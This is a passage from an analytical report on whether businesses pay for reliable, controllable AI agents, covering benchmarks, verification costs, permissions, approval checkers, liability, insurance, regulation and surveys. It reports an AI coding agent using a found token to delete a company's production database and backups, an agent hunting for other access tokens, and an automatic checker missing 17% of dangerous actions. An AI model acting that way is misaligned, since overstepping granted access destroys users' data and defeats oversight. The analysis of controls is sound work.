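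Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% makes the tasks much shorter. At its release in August 2025, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of work, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes. The shorter horizon fits the clustering that METR found, since an agent that can't do certain kinds of task will fail at some short ones too.

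Many businesses would want 99% reliability, but METR does not publish a figure for that level. It says it would need many more tasks, which would have to be very short, and that a few faulty ones could distort the result. A buyer testing an agent would also need many tasks. To be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time, the buyer would have to watch it complete about 300 tasks in a row without an error.

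In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that horizons had doubled roughly every 131 days since 2023, but its estimates remain imprecise. When it enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 for that release, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, to 214 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the release, at 320 minutes, with a plausible range from 170 to 729. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

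Later analyses support the trend more than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The 80% horizons, which matter more to businesses, are even less certain. METR (2026) found in March that they were more sensitive to modelling assumptions than the 50% horizons. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) showed that two-minute tasks are almost as difficult for AI as 30-minute ones. A small change in ability could therefore greatly change an 80% horizon in that range, such as GPT-5's.

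METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models' ability kept growing exponentially on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but they remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

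Agents also do worse at companies' own work than on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives data on how the company's researchers use agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the commentator Naam compared these data with a benchmark-based estimate that put the best model's 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on September 1. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. Part of the gap arose because OpenAI's researchers were not using the best model, but the gap was still 33-fold when Naam compared like with like. He also lists the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. If 15% were, an agent would have to complete 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall.

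In the same data, the length of a task was a poor guide to whether an agent would complete it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. If the risk of failure were constant per minute of work, an agent that succeeded at 80% of 12-minute tasks would complete only about 4% of three-hour ones. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

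More capable models have not yet closed this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from her employer, the research organisation Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### When checking costs more than the work

An unreliable agent can still save time if a person catches its mistakes, but checking takes time too. Suppose a task takes an employee T minutes. Giving it to an agent takes i minutes of instruction and c minutes of checking, and the employee redoes the task whenever the agent has failed. The employee then spends i + c + (1 − p)T minutes on average, which is less than T only if

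i + c < pT

For example, suppose an employee needs 30 minutes to write a contract summary and three minutes to request one from an agent. Checking the agent's summary properly takes 25 minutes, because the employee has to read the contract anyway. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time and the employee rewrites the failures, each summary takes an average of 3 + 25 + 3 = 31 minutes, which is longer than working without the agent. If the output takes only five minutes to check, as with a spreadsheet whose totals must match, and the other times stay the same, the average falls to 11 minutes.

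The employee could also check only one summary in ten. The last column of the table applies if each uncaught mistake takes five hours to fix.

| Agent's success rate | Five-minute check on every task | 25-minute check on every task | 25-minute check on one task in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.0 minutes | 31.0 minutes | 32.8 minutes |
| 99% | 8.3 minutes | 28.3 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| 99.9% | 8.0 minutes | 28.0 minutes | 5.8 minutes |

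If the employee checks everything, raising the success rate from 90% to 99% saves less than three minutes. The large saving comes from no longer checking most of the work, which is safe only at the higher rate. In the formula for the value of a task, a higher p therefore also lowers k, the cost of running the system and checking its work. But the buyer has to know that the rate is 99%, because an employee who spot-checks an agent that succeeds 90% of the time loses more time than one who checks everything.

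Human review helps explain why coding assistants sold so well before they were very reliable. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a programmer reviews an assistant's output before it takes effect, whereas a customer-service agent often acts without review. They conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably at 10% of tasks may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

### Checking as the scarce input

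If agents keep getting cheaper and faster while people do not, human checking becomes the bottleneck. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds an economic model of this bottleneck, in which cheaper computing and accumulated knowledge lower the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result rises with the wages of scarce experts and the time it takes for mistakes to show. People can judge a chatbot's answer or a generated picture almost at once, which the paper says is why such products found customers early. An engineer, by contrast, may wait years to learn that a drainage plan was wrong.

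The paper predicts that companies will deploy agents despite the bottleneck, without checking them, because the savings are too tempting, and that hidden risks will build up. This is a problem for the commercial case for restriction, because a company that stops checking its agent saves money immediately and may never pay the full cost of an eventual mistake if it falls on customers or the public.

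The prediction depends on verification remaining expensive, and for some software it is becoming much cheaper. Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program has a stated property, such as never reading memory it should not. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this suits language models unusually well. It does not matter if a model makes up nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. A buyer with a proof checker therefore needs only a high pass@k. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is good enough, since the nine failures use computing power but nobody's time.

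Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a practical application of the idea. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and in some cases it had to repair the code before it could prove anything. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

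These proofs replace a particular kind of checking. For one library, they show that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Somebody still has to decide which properties are worth proving, and a payment program with no memory errors can still pay the wrong supplier. Most office work, including the contract summary, has no specification precise enough for a proof.

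Automated checking also has mixed effects on the market for restricted AI. A buyer can forbid an agent to deliver code without a valid proof, and this restriction makes the agent more valuable. But a proof that passes the check is just as valid from a cheap, unrestricted model as from Claude, so a company has less reason to pay extra for a seller it trusts.

### Which restrictions make an agent more reliable

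Much of what makes a model reliable is its general ability, which every seller wants regardless of its views on safety. Rabanser and colleagues found that the three companies' best models had similar overall scores in their tests, and called the plateau industry-wide. If a stricter approach to safety made models markedly more dependable, Anthropic's should have scored noticeably higher.

Claude models did have an advantage in calibration, which measures whether answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Training models to be honest may explain this, though the study did not examine the cause. Calibration helps a buyer decide which answers to check, and it is probably the study's best evidence that reliability and safety go together. But it concerns a model's stated confidence in its own work and has little to do with which tasks the model declines.

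Some restrictions raise reliability. A fixed workflow leaves fewer steps for the model to get wrong. If ordinary software handles 40 of the 50 steps in a task and a model that is right 99% of the time handles the other ten, the chance of success rises from 61% to 90%. A narrow scope keeps the agent away from work it does badly. If a company gave OpenAI's agents equal numbers of training-run checks and complex inference coding tasks, they would succeed about 52% of the time. If it gave them only the checks, they would succeed 79% of the time, with no change to the model.

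Asking before acting helps only if an agent's confidence is lower on the tasks it is likely to fail. Suppose an agent would fail at ten tasks out of 100, and it refers the 15 in which it has the least confidence to an employee. If those 15 include eight of the ten failures, the agent succeeds at 98% of the tasks it keeps. If its confidence is unrelated to its failures, the 15 will include one or two failures on average, and its success rate stays at 90% while the employee has 15 more tasks to do. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents had generally become better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models had become worse. Asking before acting should therefore work better in customer service than in open-ended research, where it is needed most because people find mistakes hardest to spot.

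Overall scores show a similar difference, with reliability improving moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months and barely at all on GAIA. The team suggested that τ-bench's more structured tasks make consistent behaviour easier, which would support the case for bounded agents. But the two benchmarks contain different tasks and the agents used different tools for each, so the difference might also come from task difficulty or the way the team ran the tests. A direct test would give one model the same refund requests twice, once with a fixed procedure and once with freedom to choose its own steps, and count the errors and minutes of human help in each case.

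Refusing to answer dangerous chemistry questions doesn't make an agent more reliable at processing invoices, and neither does removing its knowledge of virology. Rabanser and colleagues make the same distinction. They define safety as a limit on the damage an agent does when it fails at legitimate work, and they separate this from tests of whether a model complies with harmful requests. An agent could pass all of those tests and still refund the wrong amount, which was the most common kind of violation on τ-bench for every model in the study.

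Premise 2 is therefore true of fixed workflows, narrow scope and, if the agent is well calibrated, asking before acting. A buyer can impose all of these restrictions on almost any capable model, including one sold with few restrictions. A seller can charge for them only if it makes them easier to set up or harder for the agent to bypass, as with permissions and approvals.

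## Controllability: permissions, records and responsibility for errors

Permissions and approvals matter most when an agent makes an unexpected mistake. On 24 April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and recent backups of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The deletion took nine seconds. Anthropic is the company best known for arguing that safety makes AI more commercially valuable, but using its model did not prevent the deletion.

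### What a permission limit would have saved

The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of PocketOS's system when it found that some login details did not match. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), instead of stopping to ask for help, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* adds that the agent used an access token it had found, and that PocketOS had not realised what the token allowed.

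Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of his customers could not operate their businesses without the company's software. The crisis lasted 30 hours. PocketOS eventually got its data back, although The Verge warns that part of the story rests on the chatbot's account of what it did.

Crane blamed the systems around the model more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* reports that he pointed out that Railway's interface deleted a volume on a single command without asking for confirmation. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, and the tokens had such broad permissions that an agent working on the test copy could reach the live one.

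A token limited to the test copy would have made the deletion impossible, whichever model was running. A confirmation step would have given somebody a chance to notice the mistake. Separate backups would have let PocketOS start restoring its data immediately after the deletion. A stop button would have made no difference, because the deletion took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to react.

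A limit like this pays for itself if

N × q × L > C

where N is the number of tasks the agent does, q is how much the limit reduces the chance of a disaster on each task, L is the loss from a disaster and C is the cost of the limit. Suppose a company gives an agent 2,000 tasks a year, a deleted database would cost it $200,000, and an engineer needs $2,000 worth of time each year to keep the agent's tokens narrow. The limit is worth having if it prevents more than one disaster in 200,000 tasks, which at this company means one a century. No company could measure a rate that low by watching its own agent, so buyers have to learn about such risks from other companies' accidents.

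### Permissions, workspaces, records and undo

In the formula for the value of a task, most controls lower h, the cost of an error, and raise k, the cost of running and checking. Controls differ in how much labour they need and how much work they rule out.

Permission limits barely slow an agent down, because a computer checks them instantly. It takes labour to decide which permissions each agent needs and to revise the list when its work changes. If the list is too short, the agent cannot do some of its tasks, and s falls.

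A spending limit also doesn't prevent mistakes below the limit. In Hinton's *An AI Agent Can Pass Every Check And Still Make A Payment* (2026), Raja Hassan Fayyaz of Shufti, an identity-verification company, gives the example of an agent that is allowed to manage payments of up to $5,000 and sends $4,000 that the account's owner never meant to pay. If the agent makes the same mistake on 20 invoices, the owner loses $80,000, unless there is also a cap on the daily total.

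A sandbox is an isolated workspace where the agent's commands cannot affect anything outside. It can reduce h almost to zero for work that stays inside it, such as writing a program or analysing a copy of some sales data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the controls in the company's coding agent, calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance. Someone has to configure each new ability, and any task that needs the internet or the host computer breaks the isolation. A sandbox is therefore little use for paying invoices, because that work has to change something outside it.

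Logs lower h only after something has gone wrong. An engineer who can see which command deleted the data can start repairing it sooner. Logs can also raise p, the chance of success, if a company uses them to find tasks its agent keeps failing and assigns those tasks to people. Logging doesn't noticeably slow the agent, but the company pays for storage and for somebody's time to read the records. If the provider keeps the logs instead, this leads to the conflict over data retention.

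The ability to stop an agent is valuable when damage builds up slowly, as when an agent sends a wrong price to one customer after another. When damage happens fast, the buyer needs a way to undo it. Being able to undo actions lowers h, and it can also lower k because people have less reason to check an action they can reverse. For example, in its automatic approval mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, edits files inside a project without any check, since programmers normally keep earlier versions and can review the changes. Undoing changes requires storage and the discipline to keep good copies where the agent cannot reach them. Many business actions cannot be undone, including sending an email and most payments to a fraudster.

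### What approval costs

Approval takes a person's time at every risky step, so it is usually the most expensive control. It also halts the agent until somebody answers. By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests and that repeated approval leads to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention.

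The 93% figure is weaker evidence of carelessness than it looks, because a perfectly careful user would accept 93% of requests if 93% of the agent's proposed actions were fine. The control does create work for users, who have to answer about 14 requests for each one they turn down.

Anthropic's automatic mode replaces most of these requests with a second AI model, which checks any action that could do real damage. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot mislead it. Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 real actions from its employees' work, and it blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. When the checker blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. The system calls in a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

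The checker also missed 17% of dangerous actions in a set of 52 real cases where Claude had gone further than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not given it permission to overwrite the shared record of earlier versions.

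An invented example shows when a person's approval is worth its cost. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a week, two of them dangerous, and the employee who reviews every action costs $60 an hour. A careful employee spends 15 seconds on each request and catches 95% of dangerous actions. A hurried one spends three seconds and catches 20%. The automatic checker catches 83%. The table leaves out its running cost, which is very small, and the few harmless actions it blocks.

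| Who approves the actions | Weekly cost of approval | Total weekly cost if a dangerous action costs $5,000 | Total weekly cost if it costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Hurried employee | $50 | $8,050 | $850 |
| Careful employee | $250 | $750 | $300 |
| Automatic checker | about $0 | $1,700 | $170 |

The careful employee is the cheapest choice when a dangerous action costs more than about $1,040, and the checker is cheaper below that. Anthropic gives similar advice. It offers the automatic mode to people who would otherwise skip approvals, or whose tasks do not justify the effort, and says that the mode should not replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure. The hurried employee does badly in both columns, and a company may not know that its own employee is hurried.

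### Users loosen controls with experience

Experienced Claude Code users skip manual approval more often than new ones, which may suggest that businesses value control less than advocates claim. The best data on this come from *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), for which Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its products. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without manual approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, they did so more than 40% of the time.

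People also left the agent alone for longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to more than 45 minutes, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. The median stayed at about 45 seconds. Because the increase was smooth and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, The Decoder attributes it to several causes, including growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

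Some of the rise in automatic approval may not come from users growing to trust the agent. Anthropic points out that Claude Code's default is manual approval, so some users may have taken a while to choose the setting they always wanted. People who found the agent untrustworthy may also have given up long before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group. Neither explanation helps the commercial case for approvals much, because customers who switch off a feature at the first opportunity were probably not paying for it.

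But experienced users still supervised the agent. They interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions, according to jc-aiwiki. They apparently preferred to watch the work and step in rather than approve each action in advance. This is sensible for a programmer who can undo a bad edit, but it would be a poor choice at PocketOS, where the damage was complete before anyone could interrupt.

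Demand for controls is therefore likely to shift as agents improve, with customers paying longest for the controls they do not notice. An approval step that costs $250 a week is easy to justify when an agent attempts two dangerous actions a week, but much harder when it attempts two a year. A narrow token costs nothing per action, so users have less reason to remove it.

### Who pays for an AI system's mistakes

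The value of control also depends on who has to pay for an error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal heard a claim by Jake Moffatt, who had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days, but according to a page on the airline's website, he could not.

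Air Canada argued before a tribunal that it was not responsible for what its chatbot had told a customer. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. A restricted chatbot that only quoted the relevant page, or passed questions about refunds to an employee, would have avoided the claim.

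The ruling moved the cost of the error from the customer to the company, which raises h and makes control worth more. But the payment was only C$812. If a chatbot saves an airline C$5 per conversation, that payment cancels the savings from about 160 conversations. The airline still saves money if it pays less often than that, and few customers take a company to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars. Liability creates a strong demand for control only where single errors are costly or many people can claim at once.

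In October 2025 the Australian arm of the consultancy Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of a A$440,000 government contract. Its report on a welfare compliance system had cited academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, the firm disclosed that it had used a model from OpenAI. Newspapers around the world covered the story, which also damaged the firm's reputation for accuracy, and consultancies rely on that reputation to win work.

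Deloitte wanted a report and the model was allowed to write one, so a refusal or a permission limit would not have helped. Deloitte needed a record of where each reference came from, and someone to check that the references were real. Elicit sells this kind of auditability to researchers, but a firm can also get it by paying a junior employee to look up every footnote, whichever model wrote the draft.

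### Insurance

A company can pass some of its h to an insurer. An insurer that understood AI well could charge less to cover a more tightly controlled agent, as fire insurers can for buildings with sprinklers. Suppose it charged $40,000 a year to cover an agent with broad permissions and $25,000 to cover the same agent with narrow ones. The buyer would then know that narrow permissions saved it $15,000 a year, even if it had never had an accident.

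So far, many insurers are moving towards excluding AI altogether. Until recently, ordinary business policies did not mention AI, so they may have covered AI-related losses by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) compares this with the early years of hacking and data breaches, which standard policies also covered without the risk being priced into premiums. Insurers responded by excluding those losses, and a separate cyber insurance market grew up to cover them.

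In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), the widest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Another excludes only personal and advertising injury, and the third applies to products and completed work. The insurer Berkley had already introduced a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional errors and the decisions of company directors.

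As of July, nobody knew how many insurers had adopted the standard forms, including Joe Lam of Verisk, the office's parent company, who helped write them. In November, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional policies, and that most businesses had not checked their cover.

The exclusions apply equally to tightly controlled agents and reckless ones. The Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI, whatever precautions the company took. An insurer might argue that an injury from a machine arose out of AI because an engineer had used a chatbot to write its manual. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in Saini's *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty,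 Marsh CEO Says* (2026) that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty".

A lack of insurance can raise or lower the value of control. An uninsured company pays the full cost of any accident, so it saves more by preventing one. But it can't earn a lower premium by being careful, and it may decide to keep AI out of risky work entirely, in which case it needs no controls there. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, argues that the withdrawal of insurance could hold back the use of AI, and proposes policies to build an insurance market that would encourage it.

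Insurers have good reason to be wary. In Lyons's example, a badly adjusted AI inspection system could pass an entire run of defective products before anyone noticed, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. A control can limit this kind of loss. If an employee inspects a sample after every 100 units and the fault is obvious, no more than 100 bad units get through before the line stops. But an insurer with little history to draw on cannot easily estimate how much such a check is worth, and may prefer not to try.

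The growth in AI-related lawsuits is a weaker reason to buy controls than it appears. These lawsuits rose by 978% between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Journal. The most common claims concerned patents, copyright and the misuse of personal data, and a payment cap or an approval step would do little about a patent claim.

Some insurers have begun to sell standalone cover for AI. Cowbell launched an AI agent liability policy for small firms in November 2026. *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) presents it as a response to gaps in standard policies. Cover that depends on controls is the most relevant to the commercial case for restriction. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced in February 2026 that it was the first company to have a policy based on AIUC-1, a safety standard from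 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. To earn the certificate, its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk, including made-up facts and attempts to hijack the agent with hidden instructions.

ElevenLabs advertises the certificate as a reason to buy. It tells customers that an agent on its platform starts up to 75% of the way towards its own certificate, and that one customer with an agent for property enquiries finished in four weeks. A seller that has built in the controls thus saves its customers work, and could reasonably charge for that. However, these claims come from a marketing page that gives neither the premium nor the discount for passing the tests. Without those figures, the certificate shows that a seller expects customers to value tested controls, but not how much they would pay.

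### Rules for banks and for high-risk systems in Europe

Law can create much stronger demand. If the law bars a bank from using an agent that keeps no records, then s and the agent's value are both zero, however capable or cheap the agent is. Advocates of restricted AI often mention regulated industries for this reason, but the rules for banks in the United States are less strict than this argument assumes.

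In April 2026, the main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on the risks of statistical models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), explains that the new guidance leaves out generative AI and agents because they are novel and changing quickly. Even for the models it covers, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. According to footnotes in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), however, regulators can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk, and a bank's own risk management should determine the controls on any AI that the guidance omits.

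In November the OCC published a separate framework for bank examiners. Following a presidential order, the framework uses the term "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. It applies mainly to generative AI and agents. OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow. It gives the example of a simple agent authorized to start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents.

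Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises a framework whose controls are much like those PocketOS lacked. A bank may record what an agent can access and do, decide when a person must approve or suspend its actions, and test how it would recover from a failure. The law firm stresses that the framework creates no binding requirements.

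Examiners' questions fall well short of a ban on systems without records, but they can still influence what a bank buys. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reports that examiners had begun to ask about AI in routine examinations by June. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of American banks, now have a list of questions, documents and risk levels to work from, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A bank that can produce a log and a list of permissions will spend less time on such questions than one that has to reconstruct them. This lowers k and probably makes cautious managers more willing to approve an agent.

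The European Union's AI Act imposes binding duties on AI systems with uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing whether a person should get credit. These systems must record events automatically, and their design must let people understand and override their output and stop the system. Companies that use them must assign competent people to oversee them and must keep the logs for at least six months. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

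But these duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, it postponed them to 2 August 2028. A seller that had its logs and override buttons ready by the original date for the listed uses spent the money 16 months before the law required any customer to have them. Because this demand comes from legislation, lawmakers can also remove it.

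Once the duties apply, they will shut out systems without records and oversight, but they will not necessarily let anyone charge more, because every lawful competitor will have the same features. Similarly, carmakers in most countries cannot sell a car without seat belts and cannot charge extra for including them. The duties will mainly protect careful sellers from being undercut by careless ones, which supports premise 5, that less restricted rivals cannot take the market.

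The Act's duties also concern the finished system and how people use it. A company could build a tool for screening job applicants on an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, and add the logs and the stop button itself. The Act will require controls around the model, but the model itself can have few restrictions.

### Who earns the money from control

Many controls already come from outside the company that makes the model. *When An AI Agent Calls Your Insurer, Who Sent It?* (Hinton, 2026) reports that at least five large American banks block outside AI agents from customers' accounts, and the brokerage Charles Schwab stops Meta's Muse agent from moving money. A blanket ban blocks cautious and reckless agents alike, so the maker of a cautious agent gains nothing from its caution until banks can tell the two apart.

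Other companies want to supply this control over agents. Shufti's product, which went on sale in October 2026, links an agent to a verified person or business and compares each action with what that owner approved. It sends anything outside the approval back to the owner. Beinsure's *Microsoft Project Perception targets AI agent insider security risks* (2026) reports that Microsoft has described tools that monitor a company's agents and control their permissions. These products are good evidence both that businesses want control and that they can buy it separately from the agent.

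The maker of the model still affects how often an agent attempts something dangerous. The average loss per task from such attempts is roughly

a × m × d

where a is how often the agent attempts a dangerous action, m is the share of attempts that approvals and other checks miss, and d is the damage from each one that gets through. Training mostly changes a. Approvals change m, while permissions, sandboxes and backups change d.

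The average loss from an agent's dangerous actions is the rate of attempts times the share that checks miss times the cost of each miss, so reducing one of these makes reducing the others less valuable. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous action in 1% of tasks, the checks miss 17% of attempts, and each miss costs $5,000. The average loss is $8.50 per task, and a model that makes half as many attempts saves $4.25. If the buyer moves the work into a sandbox where a miss costs only $50, the same model saves about four cents. A buyer with good controls therefore has little reason to pay extra for a well-behaved model.

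The maker has a better chance of charging for good behaviour when the buyer cannot restrict the agent tightly because the task is open-ended and nobody knows in advance what access it will need. The accident at PocketOS began with behaviour that Anthropic had seen before. Anthropic reports that its internal incident log includes an agent that met a login error and began searching files for other access tokens. An outside company can block such a search, but only the maker can train the model to ask for the right token instead.

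## What businesses say they want and what they buy

Premise 3 of the commercial argument is that buyers notice when an agent has been trained to behave well and pay for the difference. Otherwise the training earns the agent's maker nothing extra. This premise builds on premise 1, that unreliability and lack of control keep buyers from using AI they would otherwise adopt. Surveys are the main evidence for premise 1. Payments are a better test of premise 3, because a manager can tell a pollster that safety matters without spending anything.

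### The worries of companies that already use AI

Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) surveyed 3,235 senior managers in 24 countries in August and September 2025. It asked which AI risks their organisation was "most concerned about" and let them choose more than one. The most common choice was data privacy or security, at 73%. Legal and regulatory compliance had 50%, and governance and model quality had 46% each.

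However, every organisation in the sample already used AI daily, and 84% were increasing their investment in it. Their worries may have limited what they used AI for, but had not kept them out of the market. The list of answers given to the managers also contained only risks. When asked what made AI hardest to fit into existing work, they put employees' lack of skills first.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) bears more directly on premise 1, because it covers obstacles to further use. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds named security and risk as the top barrier to using agents at full scale, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty or technical limits. But the respondents worked on AI governance, risk or investment, and a risk manager is more likely than a sales director to see risk as the main obstacle. Both consultancies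 also sell advice on the problems they found.

Camunda sells software that coordinates and controls automated processes. For its *State of Agentic Orchestration & Automation* (2026), a research firm surveyed 1,150 people involved in automation at American, British, German and French organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Although 71% of the organisations used agents, only 11% of their projects with agents had reached everyday use in the previous year. Asked what was holding them back, 84% chose the business risk of AI "when IT does not have appropriate controls in place". That wording almost guarantees agreement, since few managers would say they were unconcerned about AI without appropriate controls. Only 39% said that they did not trust AI with critical tasks, compared with 42% who had doubts about using agents where they add no value.

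Many companies also deploy agents without the trust or controls they say they need. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries, commissioned by the software company SAS. Nearly 90% said agents played some part in their organisation's decisions, but only 66% said they trusted such agents. At least a fifth must therefore work at organisations that use agents they do not trust. In Deloitte's sample, 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature system for governing them.

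One explanation is that companies value control less than they say and will not wait for it. Another is that they want it but lack people who can set it up. Nearly 60% of McKinsey's respondents blamed gaps in knowledge and training for slow progress on responsible AI, which supports the second explanation. If that is the main problem, a seller could charge for building the controls into its product.

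McKinsey also found that companies spending $25 million or more on responsible AI were far more likely to report that AI had changed their operating profit by more than 5%. It concluded that such spending does not hold back innovation. But a company that spends this much on responsible AI probably has a very large AI programme, which could explain both the spending and the reported effect on profit.

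### Firms that see no use for AI

National statistics offices, which survey businesses of every kind and have no product to sell, report very different results. Statistics Canada's *Analysis on artificial intelligence use by businesses in Canada* (2026) draws on 9,251 responses from April and May 2026. Two in five businesses said that AI was not relevant to them. The most common barrier to using AI was cybersecurity or privacy, which only 13.4% of businesses named, followed by cost at 10.6%. A year earlier, Statistics Canada had asked businesses with no plans to adopt AI for their reasons. Of these, 78.1% said AI was not relevant, 8.1% cited privacy and security, and 7.6% said the technology was not yet mature enough.

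American firms give similar answers. In North Carolina, where AI use closely matches the national average, 56% of firms had no plans to use AI in the following six months. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that these firms most often said AI did not apply to their business, and next most often that they knew too little about what it could do. Among American non-users, 61.6% consider AI inapplicable, according to the education news site Poets & Quants (2026).

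European surveys put skills first, largely because they cover only firms that have considered AI, which leaves out a roofer who never considered it because he sees no use for it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the Bulgarian chamber of commerce (BCCI), gives figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. Of the firms covered, 70% cited a lack of expertise as a reason for not using AI, 54% cited unclear legal consequences and 53% cited privacy. Only 18% said that AI would not be useful. The German figures in Destatis' *Reasons against the use of artificial intelligence technologies, by employment size class* (2025) are much the same, and 45% of the German firms also had trouble with the availability or quality of their data.

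| Survey | Who answered | Most common answer | Share naming privacy or security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | Companies that use AI daily | Privacy or security | 73% |
| BCCI, from Eurostat | EU firms that had considered AI | Lack of expertise (70%) | 53% |
| Destatis | German firms that had considered AI but did not use it | Lack of knowledge (71%) | 53% |
| Statistics Canada, 2026 | Canadian businesses of all kinds | AI not relevant (40%) | 13% |
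| Statistics Canada, 2025 | Canadian businesses with no plans to adopt AI | AI not relevant (78%) | 8% |

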